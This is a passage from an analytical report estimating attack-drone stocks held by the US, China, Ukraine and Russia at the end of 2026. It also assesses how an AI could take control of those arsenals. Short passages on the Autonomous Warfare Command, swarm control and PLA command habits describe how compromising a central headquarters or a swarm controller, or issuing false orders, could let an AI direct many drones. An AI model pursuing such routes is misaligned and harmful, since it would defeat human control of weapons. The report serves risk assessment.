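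| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Software and systems for machines to work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Less than a third of the money, $16.9 billion, would buy uncrewed systems, and it is hard to convert that sum into a number of weapons. It would buy 5.6 million small drones at $3,000 each, or about 51,000 machines at the $333,000 or so that Replicator may have spent on each. The purchase would be a mixture, probably including uncrewed combat aircraft that cost far more than $333,000 each. Without a list of what the department intends to buy, it is impossible to tell from the budget whether the stock will grow by tens of thousands or by millions.

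Hegseth has also asked for roughly $50 billion as a one-time investment in autonomous and robotic systems. The administration wants to fund this through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Oliverio treats this request as separate from the $53.6 billion, but notes that the money might not all go to drones.

Congress provided the original $1 billion for Drone Dominance through a reconciliation law in July 2025, but the new request faces more difficulty. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported on 25 October that the bill's passage was in doubt. Approved money can also arrive late. Hicks and Sherman recall that Congress passed the 2024 defence budget almost six months into the fiscal year and never passed a regular one for 2025, which left most spending frozen at earlier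 levels. A request is therefore weak evidence about next year's deliveries, even when most members of Congress support it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Some of the reconciliation money would pay to start a new headquarters. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would both buy uncrewed weapons and use them in combat. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a target date of 1 October 2027 and said the department would need legislation from Congress. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt, led by West and a Navy SEAL, Max Strasiser, is preparing for the command. The team's leaders issued an internal memo on 30 November with deadlines for the next steps, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

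A single command could make takeover easier if it let one actor direct a larger share of the stock. The November release on Central Command described the department's efforts to use modular software across its uncrewed systems as a foundation for the new command. If one headquarters could send software updates or orders to every service's drones, an AI that compromised it would gain far more than by breaking into a single unit.

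But as part of the plan, Hegseth also wants to move decisions and spending closer to frontline units, and he had earlier ordered the services to equip every squad with small attack drones. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service would set up its own component of the command. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reported that the Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Squad drones do not become easier to hijack because a new headquarters paid for them. The risk of hijacking will depend much more on the design of their software and communications than on the organisation chart, and the department has not publicly settled either design.

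### An estimate for the end of 2026

The following estimate covers US one-way attack drones of all ranges, including those that a pilot steers. It leaves out interceptors, reconnaissance drones, reusable aircraft, vessels and ground robots. The first two rows use the tracker and the announced orders, while the others rely more on judgement.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, first round | 15,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 |
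| Drone Dominance, second round | 0 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Small drones bought separately by the services | 4,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| Replicator and long-range attack drones | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| **Total received** | **20,000** | **45,000** | **104,000** |
| Share used, lost or given away | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| **Stock at end of 2026** | **14,000** | **36,000** | **99,000** |

For the first round, the low figure assumes deliveries nearly stopped after August. The central figure assumes deliveries continued at about the summer pace, with a few orders still incomplete. The high figure includes every drone on the August tracker and most of Neros's bonus order.

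The second-round figures depend on how closely that round follows the first. About three months after the first-round results, companies had shipped 2,960 drones, or 15% of the orders then on the tracker. The same share of the second round's 60,000 drones would be 9,000 by mid-December, and the central figure is slightly lower in case contracts took longer to sign. If companies instead met the first round's official schedule, they would deliver half of the drones, or 30,000, by the end of the year.

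Separate purchases by the services are the largest source of uncertainty. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes a Marine Corps purchase of about 8,000 Neros drones for $17 million, and the Army has bought from Neros too. For other contracts, only the dollar value is public. Perennial, for example, has a contract worth up to $500 million for attack drones and interceptors. That could mean a few hundred attack drones or many thousands, depending on how much of the contract the department has used and on what. The high figure of 40,000 allows for several large purchases that are not public.

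The row for Replicator and long-range drones starts from the "hundreds" that Allen described and the 1,300 that went to Central Command, which partly overlap. The central figure is based on the assumption that manufacturers have since delivered a few thousand of the Replicator systems then on contract. One reason the figure is not higher is that some of those systems may be vessels or other machines that do not belong in this count.

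The share of drones already gone is a guess. Most of these drones are less than a year old, and the United States is using them far more slowly than Ukraine uses its own. However, troops crash drones in training, and the war with Iran will have used up some of the long-range ones.

The rounded estimate is 35,000, with a range of 15,000 to 100,000. The true number would be near the low end only if nearly everything went badly, and near the high end only if nearly everything went well, so it is more likely to be near the middle. The central figure fits Hegseth's December 2025 prediction that the department would deliver "tens of thousands" of small drones in 2026.

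Far fewer than 35,000 drones could finish an attack without a radio link. Long-range drones generally can, and so can some of the small ones. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that one version of Skycutter's drone can guide itself to a target even if the enemy jams its link. The department has not published the share of its small drones with this ability. If that share is between 10% and 50%, the middle count from the previous section would be roughly 6,500 to 20,000 drones.

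## China: estimating a stock that is not disclosed

China publishes no tracker of drone orders, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), do not say how many attack drones they hold. Outsiders have one well-known claim and several indirect methods, and could estimate the stock at 30,000 or a million depending on which they trust.

### The order for almost a million drones

The most repeated figure comes from Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones*, which reported that the Chinese government had ordered almost a million light one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026. The source was one unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a state-owned arms company, who also said the company was turning away other customers.

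That quotation does not mention that the drones are weapons, that the PLA is the buyer or that delivery is due by 2026. Those details come only from the reporter, who acknowledges that the type of drone is undisclosed. The headline omits the representative and presents the order as a fact. Any later article that repeats the headline without the quotation will therefore present one person's remark as an established Chinese procurement programme.

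The representative may also have had a reason to exaggerate. Defence Blog had asked about exports to Russia, an awkward subject for a Chinese arms company, and a full order book is a convenient explanation for not selling there.

A contract naming the model and buyer would confirm the order, as would a supplier's report of selling Poly several million motors or a foreign government's count of deliveries. No such evidence appears to be public, even though the delivery date has arrived.

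A lack of visible evidence does not refute the claim, because a million small drones are easy to hide. If each sits in a box of 0.05 cubic metres, the whole order fills 50,000 cubic metres. Stacked five metres high, the boxes would cover about one and a half football pitches, so a few ordinary warehouses could hold them and satellite photographs would show very little. Training enough people to fly the drones would be harder to conceal.

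China could also afford the order. A million drones at $500 each would cost $500 million, and CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does. The claimed order is therefore plausible, but there is very little evidence for it.

### What "more than double" Ukraine's output means

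Another way to estimate the stock is to start from the total output of China's drone industry and ask how much goes to the military. The best-known output figure comes from Dan Driscoll, then US Army secretary, in the November 2025 interview about the Army's million-drone plan. According to the drone news site DroneXL, he said that Ukraine and Russia each produce about 4 million drones a year and that China "likely" produces more than double that number.

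It is unclear from the published remarks whether the Chinese figure includes civilian drones, but it almost certainly does, since China is the world's main supplier of them. DroneXL puts the global commercial drone market at $41 billion and China's share at about 70%, which would give Chinese companies sales of about $29 billion. That is about $3,600 for each of the 8 million drones, far more than a typical camera drone costs. Even if much of the $29 billion pays for software and services, civilian sales could account for all 8 million drones, leaving none for the PLA. Most drones made in Ukraine and Russia, by contrast, go to the war, so the comparison is between two mainly military totals and a mainly civilian one.

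Driscoll said China "produces" 8 million drones a year, which describes output, but DroneXL's commentary on the interview later treats the figure as what China "can produce", which is capacity. Capacity is much larger than output for an industry that could add shifts or convert other factories. The article also states, without a source, that China manufactures about 100,000 small drones a month, or 1.2 million a year, which is less than a sixth of Driscoll's figure. The two numbers could be compatible if the smaller one covers only certain kinds of drone, but the article does not explain the gap.

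Neither number gives the military share, so an estimate has to assume one. If between 1% and 5% of output became attack drones for the PLA, the deliveries would be:

| Total Chinese output per year | 1% to the PLA | 5% to the PLA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| 8 million | 80,000 | 400,000 |

The estimate ranges from 12,000 to 400,000 drones a year, and the percentages behind it are guesses. Civilian output is useful mainly for showing that the PLA could buy hundreds of thousands of drones a year without straining the industry.

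### Motors, batteries, magnets and electronics

China's potential output is much larger than its stock because it makes most of the parts, both for itself and for others. DroneXL describes Chinese companies as dominant in brushless motors, sensors, batteries and circuit boards. China also produces most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which the motors need. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, judges that China is far ahead of the rest of the world in making batteries. The shortages that have delayed American drone deliveries would hardly affect a Chinese factory.

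The war in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how many drones China's motor production could support. Suppose Ukraine and Russia each build 4 million drones a year, nearly all are quadcopters, and three-quarters use Chinese motors. Chinese factories would then supply the two armies with about 24 million motors a year, enough for 6 million drones. In a war of its own, China could use those motors itself, along with the ones that go into civilian drones.

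According to Defense One's *China's burgeoning drone arsenal shows power of civil-military fusion*, most private companies in China's military drone industry make components, while large state-owned groups dominate production of whole aircraft. Some civilian suppliers already offer parts with little civilian use. Hosford found one small company, Xuzhou Shuotai, advertising a camera module that recognises targets and fits on a 10-inch FPV drone. At trade exhibitions, companies also showed stealth coatings and radio links with a range of 100 km.

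Turning parts into weapons would still take time, because civilian drone factories do not make warheads or fuzes and the PLA would have to train crews. China might need months to reach an output of several million armed drones a year. Those drones belong in an estimate of what China could build during a long war, not in a count of the weapons an AI could use if it seized control of the arsenal tomorrow.

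### Purchase notices and company filings

The PLA posts some of its purchase notices on a public website. A notice is good evidence that a particular unit wants a particular kind of drone, but many notices give a budget without a quantity, and secret purchases do not appear. The sum of all notices is therefore only a minimum. Notices for 10,000 attack drones, for example, would imply a total of 20,000 if they covered half of all purchases, and 500,000 if they covered 2%. Nobody outside the Chinese government has a sound basis for choosing between those shares, so the notices deserve little weight in an estimate of the total.

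On 7 December 2026 the state aircraft maker AVIC displayed two jet-powered one-way drones, the Cloud Shadow-200 and Cloud Shadow-500, at the Zhuhai air show. *年产量数万架，由“孔明”指挥！“云影”无人机让对手“拦不起”* (周, 陈 and 于, 2026), an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported a routine production capacity of tens of thousands a year, with more possible in an emergency. The makers use stamping and laser welding methods from the car industry instead of slower machining and riveting.

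InternetUA's *Китай хоче виробляти до 100 тисяч ударних дронів щороку завдяки автомобільним технологіям* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the same drones, names the manufacturer as Chengfei Integration, an AVIC subsidiary that also makes car parts. One of its managers said that planned output was 10,000 drones a year and the maximum was 100,000. The automated production line was still under construction.

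Two weeks before the show, Chengfei Integration (成飞集成) had told investors about the first prototype of an expendable drone, probably from the same family. Its filing, *关于新产品发布会的自愿性信息披露公告* (2026), states that the company had received no orders and was still working on development, marketing and qualification. The military might have placed an order that the company could not disclose, but a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads its shareholders. The best estimate of the number of Cloud Shadows the PLA has is therefore close to zero, whatever the factory's capacity.

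The same caution applies to other drones at the show. *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026) describes two new low-cost models "designed for mass production". That phrase describes the design and doesn't establish how many have been built.

### Parades, exercises and units

Public displays show which kinds of drone China has and which forces are learning to use them. According to Defense One, drones took part in five joint exercises around Taiwan between August 2022 and April 2025. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) describe state television footage from January 2026 of a navy unit practising against several waves of attack drones. They find it most noteworthy that drone warfare has become part of the PLA's annual training requirements. Their account suggests that attack drones are now ordinary equipment, at least in some units.

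Exercises do not reveal how many drones the PLA has, because an exercise with 20 drones looks the same whether the PLA has 5,000 more in storage or 500,000. Air shows are even less help, because companies also exhibit prototypes that nobody has bought. FlightGlobal quotes an earlier Pentagon report on the "growing numbers of autonomous and teaming systems" at such shows, but that phrase describes only the systems on display.

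A rough estimate can start from the units that would need drones. The US Department of War's latest annual report on the PLA, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), identifies six amphibious, four marine and twelve airborne brigades as the ground forces most likely to invade Taiwan. If each of these 22 brigades held between 1,000 and 5,000 attack drones, the total would be 22,000 to 110,000. The rest of the army would add more. The number of brigades is fairly reliable, but the number of drones in each is an assumption.

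### What the Pentagon report leaves out

The Pentagon's chapter on Chinese capabilities contains many specific figures but no total for small attack drones. For example, it puts China's nuclear stockpile in the low 600s and counts more than 359 intelligence satellites as of January 2024. The omission is consistent with either a small drone stock or a large one. American intelligence agencies may have a secret estimate, or they may not know.

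The report is more useful on the direction of change. It finds that the PLA has tried to quickly incorporate lessons from Ukraine about autonomous platforms into its organisation and training. But it mainly describes 2024, and China, with its factories, could have bought several hundred thousand drones since then.

The report also gives a reason to discount any official Chinese number that leaks. In March 2024 General He Weidong, then one of the PLA's most senior officers, criticised false reports to the military leadership, as well as suppliers of poor equipment. Corruption investigators have since removed or are investigating at least 26 current and former managers at state arms companies. If suppliers delivered faulty drones, or officers reported drones that did not exist, even China's leaders might overestimate the stock.

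### Why China may keep fewer than it could build

An FPV drone bought two years ago may have a radio that current jammers easily defeat. Its batteries also lose capacity in storage. In Ukraine, units use up drones before either problem becomes serious, but a country at peace would have to replace its stored drones or accept that many will not work.

The PLA also lacks the constant feedback that Ukrainian and Russian engineers use to revise their designs. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's study of the war the most systematic by any outside power, but notes the limits of learning from a war China is not fighting. Defense One adds that the PLA is apparently still deciding which kinds of drone it needs, from long-endurance aircraft that work alone to swarms. Stockpiling one design before deciding would be a poor use of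 money, even if each drone is cheap.

Geography further reduces China's need for FPV drones. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, while the drones in the long-distance part of the latest US competition flew 15 km. Chinese troops could use FPV drones from ships close to shore or after landing, but not from the mainland. China would need long-range drones for the opening attack, and it is likely to have fewer of these because they cost more.

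However, if China hopes to win a war over Taiwan quickly, it cannot wait months for factories to convert. According to the Department of War, China expects to be able to fight and win such a war by the end of 2027. A force with that deadline would want a substantial reserve before the fighting starts. At about 9,000 drones a day, the rate DroneXL gives for Ukraine, a one-month reserve would be 270,000 drones. The PLA might replace part of that reserve each year and treat the cost as insurance.

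### What the swarm demonstrations reveal

Chinese state media often publicise drone swarms. Hosford reports that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) claims one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. Its engineers said the drones could finish their mission together "even with zero signal". Morris and colleagues recount that in January 2026 state television described a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Software divided tasks among the drones and switched them between reconnaissance, diversion and attack.

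These numbers help show how much of a stock one actor could direct. If every drone needs a pilot, an attack by 10,000 drones needs 10,000 pilots. With 96 drones per operator it needs 105 people, and with 200 it needs 50, so an AI attempting a takeover would have far fewer people to deceive or replace. The numbers are almost no use for estimating the size of the stock, since any large military could afford 200 small drones.

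The demonstrations are weaker evidence than they may appear. They come from organisations that have reason to impress the public and potential buyers, and the published accounts do not show how the swarms would perform against serious jamming. Controlling 96 drones in a test also does not mean that ordinary units have the software.

PLA commanders may not want to delegate that much, either. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the PLA's newspaper consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command, while American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let frontline officers decide for themselves. Requiring approval from above would slow a human-run attack. It could also help an AI that had compromised the headquarters, because units used to waiting for orders might act on false ones. The Cloud Shadow's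 command system, Kongming, is supposed to work with the existing command networks of every service, according to 周 and colleagues. If the PLA adopts it widely, one intruder could reach more of the stock.

### An estimate for the end of 2026

The estimate below covers the same weapons as the American one, so it leaves out China's large uncrewed aircraft and converted fighters.

| | Low | Central | High |
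|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range attack drones delivered in 2025–2026 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Long-range attack drones delivered | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| **Total delivered** | **51,000** | **260,000** | **1,150,000** |
| Share used, lost or no longer usable | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| **Stock at end of 2026** | **31,000** | **195,000** | **1,035,000** |

The low case gives each of the 22 invasion brigades about 1,000 short-range drones, and the rest of the armed forces slightly more than the brigades' combined total. It assumes the Poly order was never real, or was for something else. In the central case, the PLA receives 125,000 short-range drones a year, about 1.5% of the output Driscoll described, and ends up with somewhat less than a month's supply at Ukraine's rate of use. The high case assumes Poly delivered about 950,000 drones and other companies 150,000.

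The rounded estimate of China's stock is 200,000, with a range of 30,000 to 1,000,000. The central figure is nearly six times the American one, so China probably has the larger stock, but the two ranges overlap, so this is not certain.

Fewer of these drones could finish an attack without a radio link. If all the long-range drones and, as in the American estimate, between 10% and 50% of the short-range ones could do so, the middle count would be about 25,000 to 100,000. Products such as Xuzhou Shuotai's module show that Chinese companies can supply the technology, but not how many drones have it.

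The inputs differ greatly in quality:

| Input | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| China could make millions of small drones a year | High | It dominates civilian drones and their parts |
| China's current output is about 8 million a year | Low | One official's estimate, with no definition |
| Share of output that goes to the PLA as attack drones | Very low | No published data |
| The Poly order exists and is for almost a million attack drones | Low | One unnamed source |
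| Few or no Cloud Shadow drones are in service | Medium to high | The manufacturer reported no orders |
| Attack drones held by each brigade | Low | Exercises show use, not quantities |
| Share used, lost or no longer usable | Low | Depends on storage and on how fast models date |

Better evidence about the Poly order would narrow the range more than anything else. Proof that the company delivered the order would raise the central estimate about fivefold, while there would be little support for a figure above about 400,000 if the order were shown never to have existed.

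## Ukraine and Russia: how much wartime production stays in stock

Ukraine and Russia probably each receive more attack drones in a week than the United States had received in total by the end of 2026. They also use them up faster than any other country, so production is a poor guide to stocks. Production figures are plentiful, although many are for planned output or capacity. Figures for drones in storage are very scarce, so stocks have to be estimated from deliveries and how long drones are held before use.

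### Ukraine's output

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives yearly totals for military drones of all kinds. The last total is planned production, which Serhiy Boev, a deputy defence minister, announced at a NATO conference. *Game of drones*, a study from the Warsaw research institute OSW, forecasts a slightly higher total for 2025.

| Year | Military drones made in Ukraine | Compared with the year before |
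|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 2.8 times |
| 2025 | 4–4.5 million | 1.8–2.0 times |
| 2026 (plan) | 7 million | 1.6–1.8 times |

These totals include reconnaissance drones and other types besides FPVs, so a delivery figure for FPVs alone is more useful. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* reports that Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, expected the armed forces to receive 3 million FPVs in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024. That implies about 1.2 million in 2024.

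Several larger figures for 2026 are for production capacity. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year across more than 160 companies. In July, President Zelensky said that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and will make 20 million. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the 10 million as production, while TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* describes it as capacity. The 20 million is a target that depends on foreign money, and TechRadar mentions hopes of passing 30 million within several years.

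Estimates of actual FPV output in 2026 differ by a factor of two. In June, *Сирський розкрив, скільки солдатів РФ кинула в наступ в Україні* (Ababina, 2026) reported a plan for 7 million drones, over 65% of them tactical FPVs, or at least 4.6 million. A month later, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gave a figure of 6–7 million FPVs. The highest estimate, 8–9 million, comes from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. It excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors, but Firsov does not explain how he reached it.

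Procurement records support the upper part of this range. In October the defence ministry announced that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and had ordered 5.5 times as many. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) misstates the announcement in its headline, since the ministry was describing one agency's deliveries and a rise to 3.7 times is an increase of 270%. The agency delivered 2.4 million FPVs in 2025, so 3.7-fold growth over the whole of 2026 would bring its FPV deliveries to 8.9 million. That is probably too high, because Ukrainian output was already climbing in late 2025 and the ministry's ratio covers every type of drone. A central estimate of 18,000 FPVs a day, or 6.6 million a year, seems reasonable, with a range of 12,000 to 24,000 a day.

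### Russia's plan, and the claim of 830 an hour

Russia does not publish detailed production figures, as The Moscow Times (2026) notes, though its officials sometimes boast about output. President Putin said in 2024 that the country planned to make 1.4 million drones that year. In July 2024, Janes reported, the defence minister claimed nearly 4,000 FPVs a day, about the same rate. In June 2026 Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, told a Russian newspaper that companies could supply over 15,000 a day, or about 5.5 million a year. According to TASS, the companies took a month to make 15,000 in 2023.

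The best-known number for 2026 is higher and comes from Ukraine. Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said after a military intelligence briefing that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types, according to UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026*. In April, the General Staff had already given a figure of more than 7 million, 3 million more than in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). International media have repeated these numbers, but their reports do not confirm them because they appear to rely on the same intelligence. Ukraine also has a reason to stress the threat while it is asking allies for weapons. Manturov's daily figure was a quarter lower than Ukraine's, even though he had every reason to impress his readers.

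A separate claim is that Russia already uses about 830 FPV drones an hour. The Russian news site in www1.ru's *Russia increases FPV drone production to millions of units per year* credits it only to "foreign sources" and prints it beside the 7.3 million plan. The arithmetic suggests where it came from:

830 per hour × 8,760 hours in a year = 7.27 million per year

The figure is probably the production plan divided by the number of hours in a year, later mistaken for a count of drones used. A real count would match planned output this closely only by coincidence, or if Russia fired every drone it made and lost none in training.

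### Counts of drones in use

Ukraine's General Staff publishes daily counts of Russian attacks, which are well below 830 drones an hour. It recorded 3,178 one-way attack drones by 10 p.m. on 26 November 2025 (UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine repelled over 200 attacks by Russian invaders* (2025)). Katola's *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026) reported 8,836 on one day in December 2026, or 368 an hour, and more than 10,000 on one day in October.

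Single days can mislead because fog and wind keep drones on the ground. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's war is getting cheaper* calculates from the same kind of Ukrainian data that Russia used an average of about 2,330 FPVs a day in January 2025 and nearly 7,000 in February 2026. It projects that Russia will use 2.8 million in 2026, under 40% of the production plan. At Katola's figure of 8,836 a day, Russia would use 3.2 million in a year.

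Ababina reports that Syrskyi claimed in June that Russia was using 6,000–7,000 FPVs a day and Ukraine 1.7 to 2 times as many, which would put Ukraine's use at 10,000–14,000 a day. This fits an earlier figure reasonably well. Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi* reports that Ukrainian drone units flew about 339,000 missions in December 2025, or 11,000 a day, although that count covers every type of drone and a reconnaissance drone can fly many missions.

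In November 2026 Andriy Otchenash, an officer in a National Guard brigade, contradicted Syrskyi's ratio, saying that Russia had several times more drones than Ukraine and that Ukraine had never held the advantage. Channel 24's *Более 4 тысяч FPV в месяц* (2026) gives his figure of more than 4,000–5,000 Russian FPVs a month in individual defence sectors. Both men could be describing what they see, because Russia sends its best drone units to the sectors it cares about most, and Ukrainians there could be outnumbered even if Ukraine flew more drones overall. The sector figure also fits the daily counts. At 8,836 a day, Russia would use 265,000 a month, enough to send 4,500 to each of 59 sectors about 20 km wide along the 1,200-km front.

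Data from Ukrainian brigades are older and harder to reconcile with the national totals. OSW estimated in 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPVs a month and needed about 2,500, and Euromaidan Press found that this matched testimony from multiple units. But deliveries of 3 million a year are 250,000 a month, enough for 500 brigades using 500 each, and Ukraine has far fewer brigades than that. Either independent drone units receive a large share, many drones never reach a combat mission, or OSW's estimate was already out of date. The estimate is therefore better evidence of a shortage than of total consumption.

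### From deliveries to stock

A steady stock equals the delivery rate multiplied by the holding time, whether both are measured in days or in years. If an army receives 20,000 drones a day and uses each one 30 days after delivery, it always holds the last 30 days' deliveries, or 600,000 drones.

For a given daily supply, the size of the stock depends only on the average time a drone stays in it. If half the drones stay in stock for 10 days and the other half for 50, the army holds 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 of the first group and 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 of the second, which again makes 600,000. Mathematicians call this Little's law and use it for anything that arrives, waits and leaves, including customers in a shop.

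Russia's plan for 7.3 million a year works out to 20,000 a day. The table compares that rate with Manturov's figure and with a rate close to the use counted in December.

| Holding time | 9,000 a day | 15,000 a day | 20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 126,000 | 210,000 | 280,000 |
| 30 days | 270,000 | 450,000 | 600,000 |
| 90 days | 810,000 | 1,350,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 1 year | 3,285,000 | 5,475,000 | 7,300,000 |

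At the planned production rate, increasing the holding time from 30 to 90 days adds 1.2 million drones to the stock. Doubling production while the holding time stays at 30 days adds only 600,000. The holding time can therefore matter more than production, although most news coverage is about production.

The rule works best when deliveries are steady. If output doubles over a year, deliveries in the last weeks are nearly 40% above that year's average, and a 30-day stock would be about 810,000 drones instead of 600,000. The rule also assumes that the army uses or discards drones about as fast as it gets them, which may not be true of Russia.

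### Why the holding time is short in war

The main reason is that demand exceeds supply. A brigade that wants 2,500 drones a month and gets several hundred has little reason to save them. Supply has grown since OSW made that estimate, but commanders have also found more uses for drones. In August 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said they had 14% of what they needed to run their campaign against Crimea at full capacity (PBS's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*). That campaign needs longer-range drones than FPVs, so the percentage does not apply to the front line, though the same forces are short of both money and drones.

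Jamming adds to the demand for drones. OSW cites estimates that jammers neutralised up to 75% of the drones both sides used in 2024, so a crew may use up several before one gets through.

Designs also become outdated quickly. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* describes engineers who receive performance data from combat units and send back modified drones within weeks. It also reports that a jamming technique may stop working within a month if the other side adapts. Russia may be more exposed to this problem, because the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds that Ukraine usually innovates first, while Russia is good at copying and scaling up. An army that buys a proven design in huge numbers risks still holding many of them when the design stops working.

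Some delays keep drones in stock longer. Just Security reports that some Ukrainian brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them, and that units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives. The time spent on rework counts towards the holding time, but the time an order waits at the factory does not. Ukraine's drone forces also operate more than 250 models, according to OSW, so a unit may have plenty of drones but lack the right batteries or trained pilots. Commanders may also save drones for an offensive, and bad weather forces units to hold them back.

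Ababina writes that the total number of FPV drones in Ukraine already exceeds the number of Russian troops there, which Syrskyi put at 721,300. If this total means drones on hand, and deliveries were between 12,500 and 19,000 a day, the holding time was at least 38 to 58 days. But the total could instead include all drones made or bought over some period, so it only weakly supports a holding time longer than a month.

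### The missing Russian drones

According to Syrskyi's figures, Russia used 30–35% as many FPVs in June as its production plan called for. Ukraine's equivalent share, based on 18,000 deliveries a day, was about 57–78%. The difference needs explaining, because Russia would hold millions of FPVs if it were storing the rest.

Russia may be making fewer drones than the plan calls for. At Manturov's rate, the share rises to 40–47%. Ukrainian observers also miss some Russian drones, especially those that crash soon after launch, whereas Ukraine can count its own launches. Training uses up more drones. Syrskyi has said Russia aimed to expand its drone forces from about 80,000 people to 165,500 during 2026. If each new recruit wrecked five drones while learning, training losses would total about 430,000.

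The remaining possibility is that Russia is deliberately stockpiling FPVs. It is probably saving some, but it is unlikely to have a hidden reserve of several million. According to Ababina, Syrskyi said that Russia plans to use 33,000 FPVs a day, and admitted that this sounds fantastic. With deliveries of 20,000 a day, Russia would have to take the other 13,000 from storage, and a reserve of a million would last 77 days. Such a plan would give Russia good reason to save drones now. But Russia is fighting an intense war, its FPVs could be obsolete within months, and the General Staff's daily counts show it firing more of them as supply grows.

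### An estimate for the end of 2026

The table covers short-range one-way attack drones, nearly all of them FPVs. Long-range drones are too few to change the rounded totals.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine: deliveries per day | 12,000 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Ukraine: holding time in days | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| **Ukraine: stock** | **120,000** | **540,000** | **1,440,000** |
| Russia: deliveries per day | 9,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
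| Russia: holding time in days | 15 | 40 | 90 |
| **Russia: stock** | **135,000** | **560,000** | **1,800,000** |

The central Russian delivery rate is slightly below Manturov's claim, and the low rate is barely above the December count of drones used. The holding times are judgements. Russia's are longer because more of its drones are unaccounted for and its industry changes designs more slowly.

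Ukraine and Russia each hold about 550,000 attack drones, with a range of 100,000 to 1.5 million for Ukraine and 100,000 to 2 million for Russia. The estimates are too close and too uncertain to say which country has more. By the central estimates, Russia received over a hundred times as many attack drones in 2026 as the United States had received in total, but Russia's stock is only about 16 times as large as the US stock.

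If the 10–50% share assumed for American and Chinese small drones applies here, each country's middle count would be about 55,000 to 280,000. Fibre-optic drones make the share harder to judge, because they count only if they can finish an attack after the cable breaks. Euromaidan Press cites military researcher Rob Lee's estimate that fibre-optic drones make up 30–50% of the FPVs in some Russian units, and puts the Ukrainian figure closer to 15%.

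Interceptors would add to the total. Ukraine made 100,000 in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026), and Just Security reports production of up to 1,000 a day by early 2026. If 30 days of production at that rate were in stock, Ukraine would hold up to 30,000 interceptors.

### Firing from a reserve: Iran in 2026

In March 2026, Iran launched "hundreds of Shaheds" at Persian Gulf states, according to Just Security. That number covers one month and one group of targets, so it is a minimum for the war with Iran. Even 1,000 would equal only about one week of Russia's launches of similar drones in 2025.

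Iran could stockpile drones before the fighting began, and a country that does so can fire far more in a month than it makes. If it has 10,000 in storage, makes 50 a day and fires 250, the reserve shrinks by 200 a day and lasts 50 days. Multiplying deliveries by holding time would give a meaningless answer here, because the stock is not steady. An estimate needs the opening stock, which outsiders rarely know. Just Security describes the defending Gulf states' stockpiles of anti-aircraft missiles draining quickly too.

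### If the war in Ukraine stops

A ceasefire would end most drone use within a day, but factories would keep delivering until their contracts ended. Ukraine probably has a large backlog, because its procurement agency's orders have grown faster than deliveries. If deliveries continued at 18,000 a day for six months and troops used almost none, the stock would rise from 540,000 to about 3.8 million, far more than Ukraine held at any point during the war.

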